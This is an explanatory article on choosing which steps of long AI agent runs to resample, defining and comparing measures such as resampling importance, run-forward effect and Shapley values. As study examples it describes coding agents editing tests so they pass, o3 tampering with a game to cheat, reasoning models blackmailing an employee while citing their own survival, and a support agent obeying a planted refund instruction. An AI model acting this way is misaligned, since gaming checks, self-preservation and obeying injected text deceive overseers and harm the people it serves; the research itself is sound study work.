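# Choosing which steps of a long AI agent run to resample

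## How an agent's run is re-run from a chosen step

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a company's order database, to do a task that takes many actions. Researchers use resampling to find out which of those actions shaped the result. They go back to a point in a finished run, have the model choose its next action again, let the agent continue to the end, and count how often the ending changes. They use this method to study why agents cheat, to repair failed runs and to train better agents. Runs now often take dozens of actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Re-running from every action costs more than most researchers can afford, so much of the recent work is about how to choose a few.

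### What happens at each step

The model only turns text into more text. A surrounding program, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a harness or scaffold, sends it the instructions and the record of everything so far. The model writes a reply, which may include some reasoning and usually ends in a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The program executes the command, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, represent an attempt as this chain of context, response, reply from the environment, next response, and so on. In the scaffolds they studied, the record keeps everything. The model's only information about its earlier work is then that record and whatever it can look up again with its tools, which makes it possible to return an agent to an earlier step.

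A *step* is one action of the agent, either a tool call or a message, together with the result it returned. A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of one attempt, including every action, every result and the outcome. The outcome is what actually happened, which can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An *outcome measure* expresses the outcome as a number, such as 1 if the agent cheated and 0 if it did not.

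Take a coding agent whose task is to fix a bug that makes a test fail. It does four things:

1. It lists the files in the project.
2. It opens the test file instead of the faulty code.
3. It edits the test so that it passes.
4. It submits.

The bug is still there, and the outcome measure for cheating is 1. Real coding agents also tamper with tests, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this among the ways they game their tasks. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents by four methods and found altered tests or test machinery in 6.6 to 6.8 percent of each method's failures.

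### Why the same prompt gives different runs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software uses those probabilities to draw one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so two runs from the same prompt should match.

Repeated runs of an agent on the same problem can give different results, even at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software problems of the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified, in twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved, and the spread persisted at temperature 0. The main cause seems to be the server.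 Willison (2025), on his link blog, quotes an analysis that attributes most of the variation to changing load. A server processes many users' requests in batches whose size varies from moment to moment, and batch size affects the rounding of the arithmetic enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

A single different token can also change the rest of a run, because the model conditions everything it writes afterwards on that token. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B, both at temperature 0, on a problem in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but from token 94 the model wrote in one run that it would search for a certain class, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first run, it then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and eventually put the new code in the wrong place. In the second,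 it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

An agent's success therefore depends a good deal on chance. One of the agents in that study, the model DeepSWE-preview on its own training scaffold, solved 34.4 percent of problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times, so it had both successes and failures on more than a third of the problems. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

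### Why one transcript cannot show the cause

Someone who had only the failed Django transcript would probably blame the misplaced code, or perhaps the assumed file location, and either guess fits the text. The successful run shows that the model could have finished the job, but it doesn't show which choice made the difference. The two runs also differ in many draws after token 94, any of which might have decided the outcome. To isolate the effect of one choice, a researcher needs many runs that are identical up to that choice.

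The most conspicuous step is also a poor guide to what caused the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and refund the customer in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harm happens when it issues the refund, but it made the decision one step earlier. In the four-step example, step 3 similarly looks like the cause, though opening the test file at step 2 may have been the main cause. It is also possible that neither step mattered much, because this agent edits the test in nearly every run of this task, whatever file it opens first. The transcript would be the same in each of these cases.

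A reader also cannot rely on the reasons the model writes down. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where models sometimes blackmail an employee. In some of their reasoning, the models wrote that their own survival came first, which looks like a motive. The researchers resampled the reasoning 100 times from each sentence and found that these statements had almost no effect on whether blackmail followed, while sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

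### The basic operation

The *prefix* is everything in the run up to a given point. Just before step 2 of the example, it consists of the task and the list of files. To study step 2, a researcher first restores the project's files to their state at that point, because otherwise the agent would find the test already edited. The researcher then sends the prefix to the same model with the same settings and draws the next action again. The agent chooses every later action afresh until it submits or runs out of steps, and the researcher scores the result with the outcome measure. This fresh completion is a *continuation*. A single continuation depends on chance as much as the original run did, so the researcher repeats the procedure from the same prefix. The resulting set of continuations is a *bank*, and its average score estimates how often the agent cheats from that point on.

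Comparing continuations from before and after a step can show whether the step changed the agent's later behavior. In a short research project on why advanced models cheat at board games, Gerson and Aditya drew 20 continuations from just before each action and 20 from just after it. For step 2, the agent can still open the faulty code in the first set, while in the second it has already opened the test file. If cheating is more common in the second set, opening the test file made cheating more likely, and the size of the gap is one measure of the step's influence.

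Resampling only the final step can change a run's outcome. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took agent runs on AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated medical diagnosis, kept all the evidence the agent had gathered, and resampled the final diagnosis ten times per run. The outcome mostly stayed the same, but for the weaker models, the step from evidence to diagnosis was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of runs.

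Redrawing a step may produce the same action again. Shah treats the redraw as the null intervention because it changes only the outcome of one random draw. If the model opens the test file at step 2 in 19 of 20 draws, most redraws will repeat that action, and the two banks will look alike even if opening the faulty code would have prevented the cheating. To compare the two actions, a researcher needs a *branch*, a continuation that takes a different action at the chosen step. Li and colleagues create branches by sampling from the model with the original action excluded. They skip steps where one action has nearly all the probability, because the model would rarely take any alternative there.

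*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects simply deleting the step because that puts the agent in a situation outside its normal range. If step 2 were cut from the example, the agent would be editing a test it had never opened, and its later behaviour would be weak evidence about the original run. The same worry applies to text that a researcher writes on the model's behalf. An action or sentence is *on-policy* if it was sampled from the studied model in that context, and *off-policy* if a person or another model wrote it.

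Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning to see whether the models would blackmail less often. Handwritten sentences changed the rate very little, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. It is less clear how far this applies to tool calls, since a command changes the files whether or not the model would have chosen it.

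### Explaining, repairing and training

Researchers branch runs for three different purposes, and the purpose decides what a good step to branch from would be.

The first purpose of resampling is to explain behaviour. Gerson and Aditya had OpenAI's model o3 play a large version of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent. o3 could give up points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. They resampled four runs, two that ended in cheating and two that ended with a hint. In one of the cheating runs, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's source code. The attempt failed with an error message that gave o3 no useful information, yet cheating was more common in the continuations that included it. A reader of the transcript would probably have overlooked a failed command. Gerson and Aditya have no firm explanation and call the evidence moderate, which seems right for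 four runs with 20 continuations per bank. GPT-5 did not show the effect. On-policy draws matter most for this purpose because an explanation has to concern what the studied model tends to do. Finding that a suspicious step made no difference is also a useful result.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) judge a proposed repair only by whether it rescues a failed run. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in a simulated back office of an online shop. A second model reads the whole failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state before that step and executes the replacement, and the original agent then continues alone. Canale and Soulis compare five such continuations with five that repeat the agent's original action, so that the repairing model gets no credit when the agent would have succeeded on a second try without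 help. The highest-scoring of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

The replacement actions are deliberately off-policy. This is fine when the aim is a working fix, but as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, a successful repair may not reveal the cause of the failure. In the four-step example, replacing the submission at step 4 with a command that restores the original test might well save the run, but it wouldn't explain why the agent edited the test.

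Branches can also serve as a training signal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives one score at the end of a run, and every step shares the credit or blame. Li and colleagues pick up to four steps per run, draw one alternative action at each, let the agent finish, and credit the original action with the difference between the two final scores. In one of their cases, an agent fixing a numerical bug read the test file at its third turn, found the relevant tolerance and solved the problem. In the branch, the agent opened the documentation instead and failed, so reading the test file earned a credit of 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single pair of runs proves little about an action. That is too noisy for an explanation, but training can tolerate the noise because it pools the credits from thousands of runs (24,000 in their main experiment). With equal time on the same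 hardware, their agent solved 41.7 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, against 36.7 percent for ordinary training. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) builds a tree of runs for the same purpose, forking where the model is uncertain and scoring each branch against the others from the same fork.

Opening the test file made the run succeed in that case, whereas in the four-step example it comes just before the cheating. An action's influence can't be judged from the action alone, because it depends on the task, on what the agent would otherwise have done and on the outcome measure. For the same reason, a rule that finds good places to repair a run may be bad at identifying why the run went wrong.

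Each continuation takes roughly as much compute as the remainder of the run, and every step under study needs a set of continuations, so covering all 66 steps of a typical failed run in *ReplayRCA* would take many times the compute of the original run. Branching again inside the branches is infeasible. *Spark* (2026), which argues for branching only at selected steps, points out that two options at each of 30 steps already give more than a billion paths.

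## Measuring how much one step changed the outcome

A researcher who samples continuations from several points in a run gets an outcome rate for each point. Three measures use these rates to score a single step. They can identify different steps as important in the same run, so the claim that a step mattered means little unless the researcher specifies the measure.

The agent in the earlier example lists the files, opens the test file, edits the test and submits. Suppose a researcher knows its true cheating rates. The agent cheats in 20 percent of continuations from step 1, and also in 20 percent of those that keep the file listing and start from step 2. Once it has opened the test file, the rate from step 3 is 80 percent. Once it has edited the test, the rate is 95 percent rather than 100, because in a few continuations it restores the test before submitting. The observed run cheated, so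 its outcome is 1.00.

### Resampling importance

The most direct measure compares the rate just after a step with the rate just before it. Gerson and Aditya used it for o3's actions. Let m be the outcome measure, A₀ the task, and A₁, A₂ and so on the steps. The *resampling importance* of step i is

E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

where E[m | …] is the average outcome over continuations that keep everything after the bar. Opening the test file has an importance of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Listing the files has an importance of 0, because the rate is the same before and after. A negative importance would mean that the step made cheating less likely.

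| Step | Cheating rate when the agent redraws from this step | Cheating rate when it keeps this step | Resampling importance | Run-forward effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the files | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2. Opens the test file | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3. Edits the test | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4. Submits | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Four steps need only four banks, because the bank drawn after one step is also the bank drawn before the next, and the observed outcome gives the last rate. But most importances are differences between two estimates, so they carry the sampling error of both. With 20 continuations per bank, the number Gerson and Aditya used, the standard error is about 0.13 at step 2 and 0.10 at step 3. The importance of 0.60 at step 2 would be clearly distinguishable from sampling error, but the 0.15 at step 3 would not.

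In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) defined the measure for sentences in a model's reasoning. They drew 100 continuations from each sentence of a model's solutions to hard mathematics problems and compared the distributions of final answers by their KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. KL divergence is never negative, so it can show that a sentence changed the answers but not whether it made a given answer more likely. For an agent with a single outcome measure, the plain difference in outcome is easier to interpret.

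Their results also show that the ranking of sentence types depends on the measure. When they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once, sentences that carry out calculations changed the answer most. When they let the model keep reasoning, and counted only redraws that differed in meaning from the original sentence, planning and backtracking sentences ranked higher, probably because the plan had already determined which calculations would follow.

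The importance of an agent's step depends on both the action and its result. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The first part compares the action with what the agent usually does at that point, and a large value suggests the agent needs better planning. The second part compares the result with what that action usually returns, and a large value suggests the agent needs better tools. In the four-step run, the result contributes nothing because the same command on the same files always returns the same text. When an agent searches the live web, much of a step's importance could come from one lucky search result.

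### Derivation 1: the importances in a run add up

Write Vᵢ for the expected outcome when the agent keeps the first i steps, so that the importance of step i is Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁. Adding the importances of all n steps gives

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

because every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Vₙ is the observed outcome, since nothing remains to redraw, and V₀ is the base rate, the average outcome of fresh runs of the task. The importances therefore sum to the observed outcome minus the base rate. In the example, 0 + 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, which is 1.00 − 0.20. He and colleagues prove the same identity as a theorem.

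The sum also shows how much of the outcome a run's steps explain. If an agent cheats in 95 percent of its runs on some task, the steps of a cheating run together raise the probability of cheating by only 0.05, from 0.95 to 1. Searching that run for a decisive step would waste compute, because the cause lies in the task, the instructions or the model.

### Derivation 2: on average, few steps can have a large importance

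Before the agent draws step i, the expected importance of that step is zero. This follows from the definition, since Vᵢ₋₁ is the average of Vᵢ over everything the agent might do at step i. Lucky and unlucky draws cancel whatever happened earlier in the run, so the importances of different steps are uncorrelated across runs. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances. By the first derivation, the sum here is the observed outcome minus the base rate p, and an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Writing Iᵢ for the importance of step i and averaging over on-policy runs,

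E[I₁² + I₂² + … + Iₙ²] = p(1 − p).

Every step whose importance is at least d in absolute value adds at least d² to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most p(1 − p)/d². With p = 0.5 and d = 0.25, this bound is 0.25/0.0625 = 4.

This bound on the average number of steps of this size is the same for a 200-step run as for a 20-step run, which is a good reason to hope that a small selection of steps could be enough. But it doesn't guarantee this, because for d = 0.05 the bound is 100 steps, and the variance could come from many small effects.

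The bound limits the average over runs, so a single unusual run can exceed it. In the four-step run, the squares sum to 0.385, although p(1 − p) is only 0.16 for an agent that cheats in 20 percent of its runs. Researchers mostly study runs like this one, bad runs from an agent that usually behaves. Cheating runs make up only a share p of all runs, so the bound on their average is 1/p times as large, or (1 − p)/d². With p = 0.20 and d = 0.25, the bound rises from 2.6 steps to 12.8.

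Both derivations concern the true importance of each step and may not hold for estimates of it. He et al. had a coding agent find the files that a bug fix would have to change. They drew eight continuations from each of five evenly spaced points in each of 38 runs to estimate 190 effects. About 5 percent of the effects were significant at the 5 percent level, as expected from chance alone, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. He et al. conclude that the uncertainty in the outcome depends more on the task than on the step.

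A simpler explanation may be that the agent rarely failed. It found all the right files in 94 percent of the 499 tasks in the full collection, and at p = 0.94 a run can contain, on average, less than one step with an importance of 0.25 or more. Eight continuations are far too few to detect steps with much smaller importance. The comparison is rough, because the 190 effects came from tasks with several target files and He and colleagues scored them by the share of files found. Still, failing to find influential steps on tasks that the agent nearly always solves is weak evidence about tasks with an even chance of success.

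### The run-forward effect and the commitment point

In Causal Agent Replay, Shah compares the observed run with continuations from just before step k. The *run-forward effect* of step k is the observed outcome minus the outcome rate of those continuations. In the example, the effect is 0.80 at steps 1 and 2, 0.20 at step 3 and 0.05 at step 4.

Listing the files made no difference, but by this measure it looks as influential as opening the test file. Restarting the agent from step 1 also resamples step 2, where it will probably open something else this time. The fall in cheating comes from resampling step 2, but it is also counted as an effect of step 1. Shah points out this problem himself.

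By the first derivation, the importances from step k onwards sum to exactly Vₙ − Vₖ₋₁, which is the run-forward effect of step k. For step 1, that sum is 0 + 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80. Subtracting the next step's run-forward effect from a step's own gives that step's importance. Both measures use the same banks, so a researcher who has one can compute the other without more resampling.

Shah's software computes a confidence interval for the run-forward effect of each step. The *commitment point* is the latest step whose interval excludes zero, and Shah describes it as the last point at which deciding again still rescues the run.

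The rule's answer depends on the number of continuations. Shah computes the intervals by bootstrap. In the simplest form, the percentile bootstrap, a program draws 20 outcomes with replacement from the 20 observed, computes the rate, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the rates. Suppose that 19 of the 20 continuations from step 4 cheat, as expected. A bootstrap sample leaves out the one honest continuation with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. In all those samples the cheating rate is 1.00 and the effect is zero, so the interval includes zero. At step 3, 16 of 20 continuations cheat, and a sample leaves out all four honest ones with probability 0.80²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. That is less than the 2.5 percent cut off at each end, so the interval excludes zero and the commitment point is step 3.

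Suppose the researcher now draws 200 continuations from each step. From step 4, 190 of them cheat, and only about one bootstrap sample in 29,000 misses all ten honest ones. The interval at step 4 excludes zero, and the commitment point moves to step 4, even though the agent is the same.

Which step the rule picks also depends on luck. At both bank sizes, the interval excludes zero once at least four continuations are honest. A bank of 20 from step 3 contains that many only about 59 percent of the time, and otherwise the rule usually falls back to step 2. The type of interval also matters. Shah reports a Wilson interval, another standard method, for the rates themselves, and for 19 cheating continuations out of 20 it runs from 0.76 to 0.99. With only one honest continuation, it already excludes a rate of 1.00, correctly, because one honest continuation proves that the outcome was still open.

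With unlimited continuations, the rule would give the last step at which the outcome was even slightly open. A researcher can avoid this by fixing in advance the minimum drop in the cheating rate that redrawing a step must produce. With a minimum of 0.10, the rule gives step 3, however many continuations are sampled. The commitment point is still distinct from the most influential step, which in this run is step 2.

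Shah tests the method on a small simulated process with three steps, of which only the middle one is pivotal. The estimator located the middle step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. This is about the easiest case for the rule, since nothing after the pivotal step can change the result. A second synthetic test concerns Shapley values, which divide credit among steps that act together. Shah's agent demonstrations use mocked tools, and he does not check the rule against a known cause in a real agent's run.

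*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* tests the rule on a harder synthetic case with four steps: a coin flip that affects nothing, a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal chance, a second coin flip that affects nothing, and a tool call that copies the retrieved value 90 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and tool call values. When the retrieval returns 1 and the tool call copies it, the run-forward effect is 0.50 for both the first coin flip and the retrieval, and 0.05 for both the second coin flip and the tool call. The paper proves that each coin flip has the same run-forward effect as the step after it in every run of this process, so no threshold can separate them. Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 simulated runs.

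The paper's remedy is to hold the later random draws fixed, but subtraction already removes the problem. Subtracting the next step's run-forward effect from each step's own gives importances of 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05. The coin flips have an importance of 0, and the retrieval has by far the largest.

### The alternative contrast and habitual actions

Since a redraw may repeat the original action, the *alternative contrast* leaves that action out of the comparison. Li and colleagues write Q(s, a) for the expected outcome when the agent takes action a in situation s and then chooses freely. The contrast is

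Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) over specified actions a′ other than a.

Li and colleagues prove that, for a step fixed in advance, the credit they use in training equals this contrast on average. They also note that if the original action could be drawn again, according to the model's own probabilities, the result would be the advantage used in reinforcement learning. The advantage is the same quantity as resampling importance, at least where the environment returns the same result for the same action.

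In that case a simple formula connects the two measures. If the model takes the original action with probability π, and the alternatives come up in proportion to the model's own probabilities, then

importance = (1 − π) × contrast.

A redraw changes the action only a fraction 1 − π of the time, so the importance is the contrast multiplied by 1 − π. Suppose the agent in the four-step run opens the test file at step 2 in one draw out of five, so 1 − π = 0.8. It cheats in 80 percent of continuations after opening the file and in 5 percent after any other action. The contrast at step 2 is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and the importance is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, as before.

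Importance and contrast differ widely when the agent almost always takes the same action. For example, an agent might run the tests before submitting in 95 percent of draws, and succeed 90 percent of the time if it runs them and 10 percent of the time if it does anything else. Its expected success just before the step is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Running the tests therefore has an importance of 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 and a contrast of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

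The importance of 0.04 measures how much running the tests explains why this run went better than the agent's other runs. It is small because the agent ran the tests in nearly all of those runs too. The contrast of 0.80 measures how much the outcome depends on running the tests, which is useful to an engineer deciding, for example, whether a new version of the agent can do without this step. In the rare run where the agent skips the tests, the importance is 0.10 − 0.86 = −0.76, and if that run fails, the skipped tests may well be the best explanation.

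A contrast depends on which alternatives go into it. Li and colleagues sample alternatives from the model at a moderate temperature, so the average leans towards actions the model might plausibly have taken. Another researcher might try only the action an expert would choose and would get a different number for the same step, so a contrast is hard to interpret without its list of alternatives.

Redrawing a step can't reveal its effect on the outcome if the agent always takes the same action there. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* considers a version of its synthetic process in which a tool call always copies the retrieved value. The call directly supplies half of the outcome, but redrawing it gives a measured effect of exactly zero. The paper treats such a zero as a missing measurement and recommends reading every effect alongside the share of redraws that changed the action.

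Resampling a step often seems to produce the same action again. He and colleagues resampled the agent's action four to six times at each of ten points in three runs, and at five of those points the agent did the same thing every time. At such points they substitute a different action, actually execute it and let the agent continue. They label these results separately because the agent is now behaving somewhat differently than it would on its own.

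Bogdan and colleagues take a middle course by discarding redraws that are close in meaning to the original. But even a redraw that differs can understate a step's effect, because the agent may take the skipped step soon afterward. Macar and colleagues found that reasoning models often bring back an idea after it is removed, so the researchers also measure what happens when the idea stays out of the whole text. The same problem would arise if an agent opened the documentation instead of the test file, then opened the test file anyway.

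### Influence, error and blame

All three measures describe a step's influence, meaning how much the outcome rate changes with the step, but people who ask which step caused a failure often mean something else.

People who ask which step caused the outcome may mean the step that carried out the harmful act. In the four-step run this is step 3, where the agent edits the test. Its importance is only 0.15, because 80 percent of continuations already ended in cheating before this step. The commitment rule tends to pick the step that carries out the act, as it did in all 60 runs of the retrieval process. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* does not count this as a mistake. Someone may reasonably want to know where the outcome became inevitable rather than which choice made the difference.

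They may also mean that the step was an error, which is different from influencing the outcome. He and colleagues point out that reviewers can agree a step was defective even though it had no detectable effect on the outcome. For example, an agent might misread a file and correct itself two steps later. A sensible action can also ruin a run. In one of He and colleagues' illustrations, an agent runs a text search that finds nothing, concludes that the bug must be elsewhere and abandons the correct directory. The search was sound and added almost no text to the record, but it could have a large effect on the outcome. Reading a long file has no effect if it changes no later action, however much of the record the file fills.

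Resampling importance compares an action with what the agent usually does at that step, so it can't measure blame, which depends on what the agent should have done. If an agent falsifies a result in 99 of 100 draws at some step, the importance of the falsification is close to zero, but the agent is still at fault. Comparing the action with the right one takes a separate calculation. One version is the *probability of necessity*, which He and colleagues describe as the chance that a failed run would have succeeded if the agent had taken the better action. If the agent never takes the better action by itself, ordinary resampling can't estimate this probability, however many draws are made.

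### Interventions and counterfactuals

The probability of necessity concerns one particular failed run, and it is harder to establish than importance, contrast or run-forward effect. In causal inference terms, those three measures are results of interventions. Everything after the changed or redrawn step involves new random draws, so each result is an average over what could happen from there. A true counterfactual describes what would have happened in the original run if only that step had changed and the random draws had stayed the same.

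Suppose, for simplicity, that one random number between 0 and 1 determines everything after step 2. The agent cheats if the number is below 0.80 when it has opened the test file, or below 0.05 when it has done anything else. An intervention draws a new number for each run, which gives cheating rates of 0.80 and 0.05. A counterfactual keeps the number from the observed run. If the agent opened the test file and the number was 0.60, it cheated but would have stayed honest had it opened another file, whereas with 0.03 it would have cheated either way. Among the runs that opened the test file and cheated, 0.75/0.80, or about 94 percent, would have been honest if the agent had done something else at step 2.

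The two cheating rates alone don't determine that figure. If, after any other action, the agent instead cheated when the number was above 0.95, the rates would still be 0.80 and 0.05, and every intervention would give the same result as before. But all the cheating runs would then have been honest if the agent had opened another file. A counterfactual depends on how the random draws turn into choices, which resampling does not reveal.

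He et al. fill the gap with a standard assumption, the *Gumbel-max* model, in which the agent adds a random number to each option's log-probability and picks the option with the highest total. A researcher can then infer which random numbers fit the observed choice and reuse them after changing the probabilities. He et al. claim a counterfactual only for the step they change. For the rest of the run, they hold the earlier history fixed and let the agent sample with new random numbers, which makes that part an intervention.

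With the draws held fixed, both coin flips in the retrieval process of *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* have an effect of exactly zero in every run, which is an advantage of this method, and the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of 60 simulated runs. But an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. With the same draws, it also reverses the changed value, so the outcome is the average of a 0 and a 1 either way, and the retrieval's measured effect is zero. Its run-forward effect is also zero in those runs. Resampling importance does better here because it gives each step a nonzero value, even though the two values sum to zero. If the retrieval returned 1, its importance is 0.45 and the tool call's is −0.45.

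In practice, few researchers could hold the draws fixed. They would need to record the random numbers behind every token, and even then changes in server load can alter the output. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* argues that providers of high-risk AI systems should keep such records, so that an investigator can later distinguish a step that had no effect from one whose effects happened to cancel. The records become less useful over a long run. After the changed run diverges from the original, the old random numbers apply to different choices in a different context, and the original run constrains the new one less and less. Once it barely constrains the new run at all, He and colleagues recommend that researchers report the estimate as the result of an intervention.

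## Steps that act jointly, replace one another or each add a little

Rerunning a few selected steps can explain a run only if a few steps, each acting on its own, made most of the difference. In other runs, two errors may cause a failure only in combination, an agent may do later what a researcher stopped it from doing earlier, or dozens of steps may each shift the outcome slightly.

### Failures that need two errors

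Suppose an agent is clearing disk space on a company's server. At step 4 it skips the backup, and at step 12 it deletes the wrong folder. The company loses data only if the agent makes both errors. The agent makes each error in 30 percent of draws, whatever it did before, so the base rate of data loss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The observed run lost data, so the two errors together account for 1.00 − 0.09 = 0.91.

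How much of this each error seems to contribute depends on how the comparison treats the other one.

| Measure | Skipping the backup | Deleting the wrong folder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one error when the other is kept | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Effect of one error when the other step is redrawn | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Run-forward effect | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Resampling importance | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
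| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

When a run fails only because two errors occur together, measuring each error's effect while keeping the other error counts the damage twice, and measuring it while resampling the other step misses most of the damage. Shah describes the extreme case, in which the errors are very rare and the two effects sum to about 2 if the other error is kept and about 0 if the other step is resampled.

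The importances sum to 0.91, as they must, but the deletion gets more than three times as much credit as the skipped backup only because it came later. If the agent made each error in 5 percent of draws, skipping the backup would have an importance of about 0.05, far too small to detect with a bank of 20. This split is a reasonable account of how the risk developed, since skipping a backup usually does no harm, but it's a poor guide to what to fix, because getting either step right would have saved the data.

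Researchers who label failed runs often blame a single step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) labels each transcript with the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) starts with all the incorrect actions that contributed and keeps only the earliest. Under either rule, skipping the backup would be the only step blamed. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every erroneous step that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected, which suits this case better.

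### Sharing the credit

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides a total among contributors that depend on one another. Imagine a run in which the agent redraws every step. A researcher then fixes the steps one at a time, in random order, to the actions of the original run, and records how much the failure rate rises each time. A step's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. Skipping the backup adds 0.21 if the researcher fixes it before the deletion and 0.70 if afterwards, so its value is 0.455. In symbols,

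φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of steps, v(S) is the failure rate when the steps in S keep their original actions and the agent redraws the rest, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out step i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before step i.

The Shapley values sum to the observed outcome minus the base rate, as the resampling importances do. A step's resampling importance is what it adds when the steps are taken in the order they happened. Its Shapley value averages what it adds over all possible orders, which removes the advantage of coming last.

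Shah tested an estimator on a simulated three-step process whose outcome is bad only if two of the steps fail. The estimated values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909 against a true total of 0.91. On the same run, the run-forward effects added up to more than the total. The test confirms that the estimator works on a tiny run with a known answer, but longer runs are much harder.

An exact calculation needs the failure rate for every possible set of steps. The number of sets doubles with each added step, so a 40-step run has about a trillion. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* describes this problem for causal models in general. Shah therefore samples random orders of the steps and pairs each order with its reverse, so that a step fixed early in one is fixed late in the other. Each order still needs a new bank of continuations for each of the 40 steps. With 50 orders and 10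 continuations per bank, this takes 50 × 40 × 10 = 20,000 continuations.

That many continuations would reduce the sampling error to at most about 0.03 per step, not counting the variation between orders. Measuring all 40 importances with banks of 10 takes 400 continuations, but with errors of up to 0.22. Reusing a failure rate whenever two orders share a set would save only about 5 percent at this scale. Shah avoids doing so because the shared estimates would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

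*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) derives an estimator that may reduce the computation needed, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The paper tests it on small reinforcement learning problems. With language-model agents, it is also unclear what it means to keep a later action after an earlier one has changed. Li, Lee and Bareinboim keep the original action only if the agent arrives in the same state as before, and otherwise let it choose again. But a language-model agent's state includes its whole record, so even a slight change in wording creates a new state, and this rule would keep almost no later actions. Shah keeps the original action regardless, so the agent could, for example, edit a file it never created in the new run.

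Testing one suspected pair takes much less compute because it needs only four failure rates: with both errors kept, with only the skipped backup, with only the deletion, and with neither. If the two effects added up, keeping both errors would give a rate of 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.51. The actual rate is 1.00, so the errors do most of their damage in combination. At 100 continuations per rate, the test takes 400. But a 40-step run contains 780 pairs, so a researcher needs some reason to suspect the right one, and a selector that scores each step separately may never pick the step that skipped the backup.

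### Actions the agent takes later instead

Suppose that at step 5 a coding agent reads the script that will grade its work, and that it cheats in 80 percent of continuations from there. A researcher replaces step 5 with other actions the agent might have taken. In 90 percent of the new continuations, the agent reads the script a little later, perhaps at step 9, and again cheats 80 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent, it never reads the script and cheats only 10 percent of the time. The overall cheating rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 percent, so replacing step 5 lowers it by only 7 percentage points. If reading the script causes the difference between the two groups, reading it at some point raises the cheating rate by 70 percentage points.

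Shapley values don't solve this problem. The reading at step 9 isn't part of the original run, so there is no original action at that step to keep or redraw.

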